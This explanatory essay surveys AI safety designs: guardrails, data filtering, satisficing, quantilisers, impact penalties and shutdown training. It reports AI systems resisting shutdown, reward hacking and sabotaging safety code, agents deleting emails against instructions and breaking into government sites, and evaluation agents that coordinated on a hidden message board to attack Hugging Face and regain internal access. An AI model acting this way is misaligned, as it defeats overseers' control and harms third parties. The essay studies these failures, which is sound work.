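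Small increases can build up. Ten answers that each scored 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects added together, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 55. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the added risk from the whole series of answers, and the guardrail can take past questions into account. A Predictor is dangerous, by their definition, if it would exceed that overall limit even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

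P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The possible Predictors are grouped by similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

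Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that all fit together, and random errors rarely do. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours harmful outcomes. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number in a working Scientist AI, so the main quantities in the theorem are still estimates.

Their definition of indifference to consequences also leaves a gap, which they illustrate with a number that moves up or down partly in response to forecasts. A fully indifferent Predictor could still steer the number towards zero from both sides. It could not do this with 5, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way, whereas zero has no opposite. The definition therefore prevents steering towards an outcome only if that outcome has equally likely alternatives that the Predictor must treat alike.

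Bengio and colleagues describe what relabelling the data must achieve but do not yet have a complete method for it. They also measure danger by what the training data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, so they could still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build around a Predictor.

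There is a serious risk that someone will build an agent around the Predictor, because an accurate Predictor would supply most of what an agent needs. A short program could use it to predict the results of a thousand possible actions and then carry out the best one. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the Predictor is unlikely to develop goals by itself, but people could still use it very effectively to pursue their own. Bengio and colleagues say that any program that acts on the predictions should be auditable and subject to the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes systems of this kind as current research.

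LawZero had about forty staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, and it had not settled on a final product. Nvidia donated computing resources that month. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany, and plans for a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

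In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio has since said that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals because he now expects trouble sooner. The group wants to show that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking, in which an AI cheats on a task and tries to hide it. So far, LawZero has a detailed design, substantial funding, and proposals for experiments to test the assumptions behind its safety argument.

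### Leaving an ability out of a general model

Developers can also start with a general model and try to remove a dangerous ability. Training the model to refuse certain requests leaves the knowledge in place. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training have proved fragile, because anyone with a copy of the weights can often restore that knowledge with a little more training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether it works better never to teach a model dangerous knowledge. The researchers used automated filters to remove text about biological threats from the training data, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on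 up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is good evidence that developers can leave a body of specialised knowledge out of a model, and that the gap can persist despite considerable effort to fill it. But the filtered models could still reason about the missing information and use it when a prompt or search tool supplied it. For a model with web access, much of the protection would depend on what it could find there. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining training data.

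The abilities that an AI needs to spread would be much harder to filter out. Copying itself to another machine takes programming, network administration and persistence in fixing errors, all skills that customers pay for in a coding assistant. A developer couldn't remove those skills by filtering out a separate set of documents on self-replication. A developer could remove material on breaking into computers, but security teams use the same material to protect them. Filtering therefore looks more useful against people who want specific dangerous knowledge than against an AI that spreads by itself.

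### Narrow systems in human hands

Building a narrow system from the start has roughly the opposite strengths. It can prevent the system from spreading by itself, but it does little to stop people from using the system's one ability to do harm.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software their company used to look for new medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the experiment the researchers had it seek them out. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many molecules that appeared to be new.

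The software had no autonomy and no interest in the outcome, and it could only propose molecules. The experiment still shows that the same narrow ability can serve opposite purposes with only a small change in what people ask of it. It doesn't show that the software would have made an attack easy. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and turning one into a weapon would take materials, expertise and a way around legal controls.

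Defenders of narrow AI can reply that its owners could restrict access and keep records of how people use it. A narrow tool also helps a criminal with only part of the work, whereas a capable agent might help with all of it. But access controls work only while the owners have the only copies, and specialised models are often small enough to run on ordinary computers. Misuse would remain a problem even if the AI had no bad goals of its own. Bengio told CBS News that people would still have to be prevented from using very powerful AIs against one another.

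Narrow systems can also become parts of a broader one. A general agent could use one program to predict the shape of a protein and another to find a molecule that binds to it, then order materials through a purchasing service. Each program would remain as limited as before, but those limits would not apply to the agent, which would gain abilities it lacked on its own.

Making AlphaFold more accurate would not make it try to copy itself to other servers. This is an advantage over a general agent, but people and other programs could still use the system to cause harm. A laboratory with a powerful molecule designer would have to decide which people and which software may use it, and these decisions would matter more as general agents became better at using such tools.

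## Limiting how far a system pursues its goal

A general AI would be much less worrying if it did a modest job and then stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed this kind of system, called task-directed AI, as an easier target than an AI that pursues long-term goals by itself. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) lists the research problems in building an AI that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

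A task-directed AI follows a series of human orders, each requiring a limited amount of effort and resources. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, lists several advantages of this approach. The AI can ask its user questions before and during a job, and it needs only enough power to do that job. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value.

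The page also warns that people who can order the system to do anything will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it. In the discussion below the page, a critic objects that people would have to take part in every medium- and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. It is also surprisingly hard, on a technical level, to describe a goal that a capable agent will treat as finished.

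### One hundred paperclips

Suppose a factory's owner tells an AI to make 100 paperclips and stop. The goal scores 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, so the 101st is worth nothing. If P is the probability that there are 100, then

expected utility = P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore try to make P, the probability of success, as large as possible. P never reaches 1, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent whose goal is a single pink car, which prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance.

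Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted, and that each recount catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes. The chance of a shortfall drops to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. Nothing in the goal penalizes recounting, so the AI never has a reason to stop. If the goal also requires the paperclips to exist at the end of the year, the AI has a reason to guard them and to treat anyone who might melt them down or switch it off as a risk to manage.

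Penalizing the AI for effort can fix this. Suppose each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001 units of utility. The first recount gains 0.009 and the second 0.0009, but the third would gain only 0.00009, less than the penalty, so the AI stops after two. However, the penalty has to cover everything the AI might use. If it covers electricity but not people's time, the AI could persuade the whole town to count paperclips. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds that every process inside the AI has to be bounded as well. A component that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible has an endless goal, even if the main task is small.

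### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing AI might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 100 paperclips. It could then skip the recounts, because a plan with one count already meets that threshold.

The rule ensures that the chosen plan meets the threshold, but it doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI chooses. A plan to build a fortress around the paperclips would also pass. Telling the AI to choose the cheapest acceptable plan would make it a maximiser again, because it would now maximise savings and have the same incentive to exploit anything not counted as a cost.

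The main objection is that a satisficer may build a maximiser. A machine that does everything possible to produce 100 paperclips has a better than 95% chance of succeeding, so building one is an acceptable plan. According to Arbital, the problem arises even if the AI can't rewrite itself, because whenever it writes a program to do part of the job, it can tell the program to take the top-ranked option as easily as any good one.

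*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models through a method that steers a model's answers without retraining it. The method maximises one main score while keeping the others above set thresholds. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, limits on how far the results fall short of the best possible. Because the method still maximises the main score, it does little to limit how far the system pursues its goal. The paper leaves open whether satisficing would stop a model from exploiting flaws in the way developers score it.

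### Choosing at random from the best

While at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to choose among good plans, which her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) calls quantilising. MIRI is the group Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. Its *New paper* (2015) introduced the method with the example of an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

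A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The distribution might describe what a careful human trader would do. The quantiliser ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the trader when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches 0.

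If the trusted distribution gives action a the probability P(a), the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, Q(a), is at most P(a)/q. This is because the quantiliser discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what remains so that the probabilities add to 1. Let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) · h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

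With an expected harm of 0.001 under the trusted distribution and q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1.

A quantiliser can reach this bound. Suppose the trader is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and one of them both makes the most money and crashes the market. A maximiser would certainly choose that action, and an imitator would choose it one time in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten most profitable actions, so it has a 10% chance of causing a crash.

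The guarantee is appealing because nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. But a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high, and reducing it to one in 10,000 with the same q would require a trusted distribution with a risk of one in a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are the natural source, but an imperfect model of those records may give some probability to actions that no person would take.

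The guarantee also applies to only one choice at a time. If an agent quantilises each of two successive actions with q = 0.01, a harmful pair can become 10,000 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over plans.

The same inequality limits how useful a quantiliser can be. If one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find a cure at most one time in 10,000. Lowering q raises the limit on success and the limit on harm by the same factor. Quantilising therefore works best when people already do the job fairly well and the operator wants something like the best of a hundred attempts.

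A quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. It can do so at most 1/q times as often as the people it learned from, so the risk is small if those people hardly ever build one. The risk would be greater if they were AI engineers, who might build one more often. A quantiliser may also still tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument based on shuffling an agent's values to several other decision rules, including quantilising, though Thorstad's objections to counting shuffled values apply here too.

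Developers already use a method close to a quantiliser, called best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so the bound holds with n in place of 1/q. The trusted distribution is the language model's ordinary output, so the bound is useful only if that output is very safe.

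Google DeepMind's researchers are doubtful about weaker optimisation in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the hope that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than doing the job properly. But the researchers expect the limit to reduce performance significantly, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning, and they doubt that it would be worth the loss.

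The paper is more positive about shortening the horizon in training. Developers reward each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, and never adjust the model in response to what happens later. Training then doesn't reward an elaborate scheme whose benefits come many steps later. According to the paper, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that this method prevented some multi-step cheating by language-model agents. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, so it could cheat by making the tests too easy. The method limits the incentives that training creates, but it cannot guarantee that a model won't plan further ahead for other reasons.

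### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty lets the agent pursue its goal but lowers its reward when it changes other things. Designers cannot list everything the agent should leave alone, so attainable utility preservation measures side effects indirectly. Alexander Turner and others developed the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

The designers give the agent several auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could achieve each one. An action that greatly changes those estimates probably has large effects on the world, and so may interfere with something people want. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

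R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R is the ordinary reward, and a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and acted optimally for that goal afterward. The number λ sets how heavily side effects count. Dividing by the baseline total puts the penalty on a sensible scale, provided the auxiliary rewards are positive.

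Suppose a paperclip AI has two auxiliary goals, each with a baseline value of 10. Using a roll of wire earns a reward of 0.5 and lowers one value from 10 to 9, for a penalty of 0.05λ. Seizing a steel mill earns a reward of 1 but raises the values to 18 and 16, for a penalty of 0.7λ. The formula counts increases as well as decreases, so the AI is also penalized for gaining power. With λ = 1, the reward minus the penalty is 0.45 for the wire and 0.30 for the mill, so the AI uses the wire. With λ = 0.5, it seizes the mill. With λ = 20, both results are negative, so it does nothing.

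The original evidence for the method came from small simulated worlds, where agents completed their tasks while avoiding damage that their rewards didn't cover. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with scores of any kind and adjusts λ as the system runs, with a mathematical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee would be valuable for frequent, minor mistakes but little help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

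The method assumes that doing nothing is a safe baseline, which it often isn't for a system already driving a car or running a hospital ventilator. It also assumes that the changes people care about would affect how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals. Because the penalty measures only the agent's own abilities, the agent might avoid it by building a powerful helper that leaves those abilities unchanged.

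Arbital raises the related worry that a low-impact AI, if it tries as hard as possible to reduce its impact, may go to strange lengths to remove the last trace of it and, in doing so, find any flaw in how impact is measured. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small goal, an impact penalty and a limit on how hard the agent pursues either. Even then, a penalty strict enough to prevent dangerous changes may also prevent good ones, such as curing cancer, which would change a great many things.

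### Letting people switch it off

People could switch an AI off when it has done enough, instead of deciding in advance how much it should do. That depends on the AI letting them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to keep going 88–95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested.

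*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models by inserting shutdown requests into records of real and benchmark coding tasks. The models could check a digital signature on each request. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for the freely available Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it took this as a reason to finish the repair quickly.

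Some models were too willing to stop. In tests without signatures, the researchers hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Qwen obeyed none. A system that stops whenever anyone asks is easy to sabotage, so a good design must also recognise who is entitled to ask. These experiments show how current models behave, but they do not test the designs that follow.

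Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) defined a "corrigible" agent as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must also avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as it develops.

One idea is to compensate the agent for being switched off. If it expects 100 points from staying on and none from shutting down, the designers give it 100 points when someone presses the shutdown button. It then has nothing to gain by blocking the button or by pressing it. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into its successors, so compensation provides only part of corrigibility. The calculation must also be exact, since slightly too little compensation gives the agent a reason to resist.

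*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) develops a more elaborate design and proves that the agent is corrigible in a broad class of possible universes. The proof covers only universes that meet a condition about preserving the agent's reward function, and the paper's simulations used toy universes.

Another idea is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that a request to stop is evidence that it is doing something wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown this way, as a game in which the agent aims to satisfy human preferences and a person tells it what to do and whether to stop. This assumes that designers can give the agent that aim. The agent must also remain unsure, because if it is already certain what people want, it learns nothing from the request.

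In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI being shut down as its only final goal. People would control the off switch, and the AI would do useful work to get them to use it. It would be as single-minded as the paperclip maximiser, but it would have a definite stopping point and no interest in surviving. It would also act as an alarm, because if it became able to break out of its restrictions, it would probably switch itself off.

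Goldstein and Robinson have not formally proved their case, and it assumes that training can precisely instil the goal of being shut down. An AI that instead wanted to stay off for as long as possible might try to stop anyone from restarting it. The main objection is that the AI's quickest way to get people to shut it down could be to threaten them or do real damage. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem of manipulation. It would help if doing its job gave the AI an easy way to shut down, but the job would have to be easier than causing trouble, which is least likely for the hardest and most valuable work.

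### Not caring when it stops

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) says an agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence the button. His theorems also imply that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

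Suppose an agent built to make paperclips is indifferent between a short life and a long one. With ordinary preferences, adding one paperclip to the long life makes the agent prefer it, so the agent may resist shutdown. Adding one to the short life instead gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown. The two lives are rarely balanced exactly enough for the agent to be indifferent.

Thorstad replies that the theorem he examines doesn't account for the request to stop. An urgent one is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to disobeying it. He compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The objection is fair if the agent cares enough about what people want, but Thornley wants a safeguard for when it doesn't.

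Thornley's solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It can prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent that always chooses X over Y prefers X, and one that chooses between them at random has no preference.

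Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The agent acts as though it could not change when it shuts down. This holds even if its goal is bad. An agent that wants paperclips would still try to make as many as possible in whatever time it has, but would not sacrifice any paperclips to get more time.

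A common objection is that incomplete preferences would expose an agent to losing trades, much as circular preferences kept an agent paying to travel between three cities. An agent with incomplete preferences would therefore have a reason to complete them. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid losing trades by making a plan and sticking to it. He accepts that some philosophers consider this irrational, but points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

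To train an agent this way, developers have it choose between the same lengths of life many times and reduce its reward each time it repeats an earlier choice. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it earns the most reward by choosing at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested this on simple agents in small grid worlds in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural-network agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They reran the language-model experiments in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results.

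The corrected results in *Towards shutdownable agents* cover four models with 8 to 20 billion weights. After training, the models chose much more randomly between earlier and later shutdowns in unfamiliar tasks, while nearly always choosing the better work for a given shutdown time. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept worse results in return for running longer. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It could raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75% by writing a script to manage its running time, but the scores would fall to 1 for the early shutdown and 7 for the later one. The average score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but the result would be worse whenever the shutdown came, so a POST agent should not write the script.

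The table gives the percentage of answers in which the system paid to influence shutdown. In the small-gain test, paying raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
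| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers on the main test. The questions were hypothetical, and nobody has yet reported whether the method works on a language-model agent able to interfere with its own shutdown. The other designs have also had few language-model tests, and those mostly cover variants of the original proposals, such as satisficing that still maximises one score, or training with a short horizon.

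The training may also make agents less useful. Thorstad considers a game in which pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. An agent with POST training presses it half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. If the short game offered one coin and the long game 1,000, the agent would average about 500. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful in realistic settings, where they can't choose how long they will run, but Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this. In one of their own questions, a model drafting a mayor's speech can ask for extra computing priority, which would improve the speech on average. Its user might well want it to ask, but a POST agent should decline to.

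POST doesn't prevent an agent from making other agents. In a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers acknowledged that a POST agent would do this if it looked worthwhile for every possible length of life. A POST-trained paperclip maximiser might therefore still fill a data center with copies of itself. The researcher pointed out that exact copies would also lack a preference about when they shut down, and that the original would not give anything up to hide them from people who might shut it down. The copies would be much easier to remove than ones that fought back. But an agent able to train a different kind of successor could create one that resisted. The researchers answer that people would probably notice the training in time to stop it.

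## Keeping a general system to one task

Many products sold as single-purpose AI are general language models assigned one job, like the railway company's timetable assistant. The company can train the model further on railway questions, instruct it to answer nothing else, or withhold the passwords and connections it would need for other work. The product stays limited to its purpose only while these measures work.

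### What narrow training changes

Developers often specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

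Flawed code alone did not cause the change. Training on the same code produced no broad misbehaviour when the requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class. In another test, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

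Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. By January 2026, when *Nature* published their work, Betley and colleagues were reporting rates of up to 50%.

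The model probably learns to act like the sort of character who would give a customer flawed code, which is simpler than learning to "write flawed code". Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to such a character, and strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but only by penalising it for changing its answers on other subjects.

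The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well but led to better behavior elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

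All of these experiments used training examples in which the model did something wrong, so they don't suggest that learning harmless material such as timetables would make a model malicious. But training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves outside it. If some of a company's training examples show an assistant misleading customers, tests that cover only railway questions could miss the worst of the damage.

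### When a model learns to cheat

Developers rarely set out to train a model on sabotaged code, but they often reward cheating by accident. If a model finds a way to pass an automatic check without doing the work, training reinforces that behavior. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing poems and simple programs. The models then cheated at new tasks and chose less knowledgeable graders when they could. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave some answers like those Betley's group had seen and tried to avoid being shut down.

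Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a method closer to the way companies train their products. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a company that tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

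The best remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This fits the explanation about character, because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to be a rule-breaker.

OpenAI later found that it had been rewarding cheating without meaning to. Its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating and the probing of systems outside the assigned task both became more common over the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the attack. The findings support the fairly modest claim that a model rewarded for small unauthorised shortcuts may take larger ones later. They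 are weaker evidence for the kind of general malice seen in Betley's experiments, because the agents' misconduct served the tasks they had been given.

### Telling an agent where to stop

Instructions are the easiest way to keep a general system to one task, but they can fail simply because the agent loses track of them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and told it not to act until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent started deleting emails anyway. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger, and the rule about waiting apparently dropped out when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run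 to the computer.

The same article describes an October 2026 paper from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which agents went beyond the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That would be a very poor record for a bookkeeper, though the rate in ordinary use may be higher or lower.

Surveys of companies sound more alarming still. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on one by the research firm EMA. But a company that uses agents a great deal will probably see some overstepping even if it is rare. If an agent oversteps with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in n tasks is

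1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each company has given its agents 1,000 tasks. A 65% chance of at least one case then requires a p of only about 0.00105, or one task in 950. Because the survey doesn't count tasks, its result is equally compatible with agents that nearly always stay within their assigned role and with much worse ones.

An agent can also remember its instructions perfectly and still exceed its remit, because it treats getting round an obstacle as part of the job. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that this needs a different remedy from a failure to recognise where the authorised scope ends. When the work changes in an important way, the surrounding system, rather than the agent, should decide whether the new action is allowed, because the agent is trying to finish the task.

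In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on healthcare. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, it ran into blocks while looking for information and broke into an Australian government website that held aggregate Medicare statistics but no individual medical claims. It also got into three other government systems. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so this case is harder to dismiss than those that began in hacking tests.

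### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case did begin in a hacking test. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that other approaches would fail. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

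Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with no legitimate way to complete their tasks began exploring their surroundings. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages for others on a shared internal service, and hundreds more agents joined over the next few days.

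METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and agreed on ways to veto one another's plans. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

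OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled about 60 as primarily trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as primarily trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not check the classifications carefully.

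The difference matters because the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they put enormous effort into defeating a check that did not exist. This is a real counterpart to Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. Because the agents still doubted that their flags would count, they acquired information and access far outside their task. One agent, however, put its evidence for an existing method at over 90% and dropped a riskier experiment.

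METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their remit, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused. Only three to six considered alerting humans, and none did.

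Even so, the agents kept some limits. When one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first obeyed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent can evidently break into a company for a test score without wanting to cause damage.

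METR's account has some limitations. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and there was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The two reports still largely agree on the main facts.

### How close it came to a swarm

Journalists and researchers soon called the agents a swarm, and some of the agents had used the word themselves. The agents had several features of a homogenising swarm but lacked the defining one, since they did not turn what they reached into more of themselves.

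| Feature | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Near-identical members | Yes: about 95% ran on the same model |
| Shared goal | Partly: separate tasks, but a common interest in fooling the scorer |
| Coordination | Yes |
| Unauthorised reach | Yes |
| Self-replication | None in METR's account: OpenAI launched the agents |
| Open-ended growth | No: OpenAI's launches and budgets limited their numbers |

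The group grew when agents came across the message board and joined, so its supply of recruits depended on how many agents OpenAI had started. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish. Activity fell sharply, whereas a self-replicating population could have replaced the lost agents.

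The text the agents wrote did survive. Agents whose budgets were running out passed their notes to others with more time left, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its methods. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier ones had left and used it to regain access to OpenAI's internal systems. Removing a group of agents may therefore not be enough if the next group can read what they wrote.

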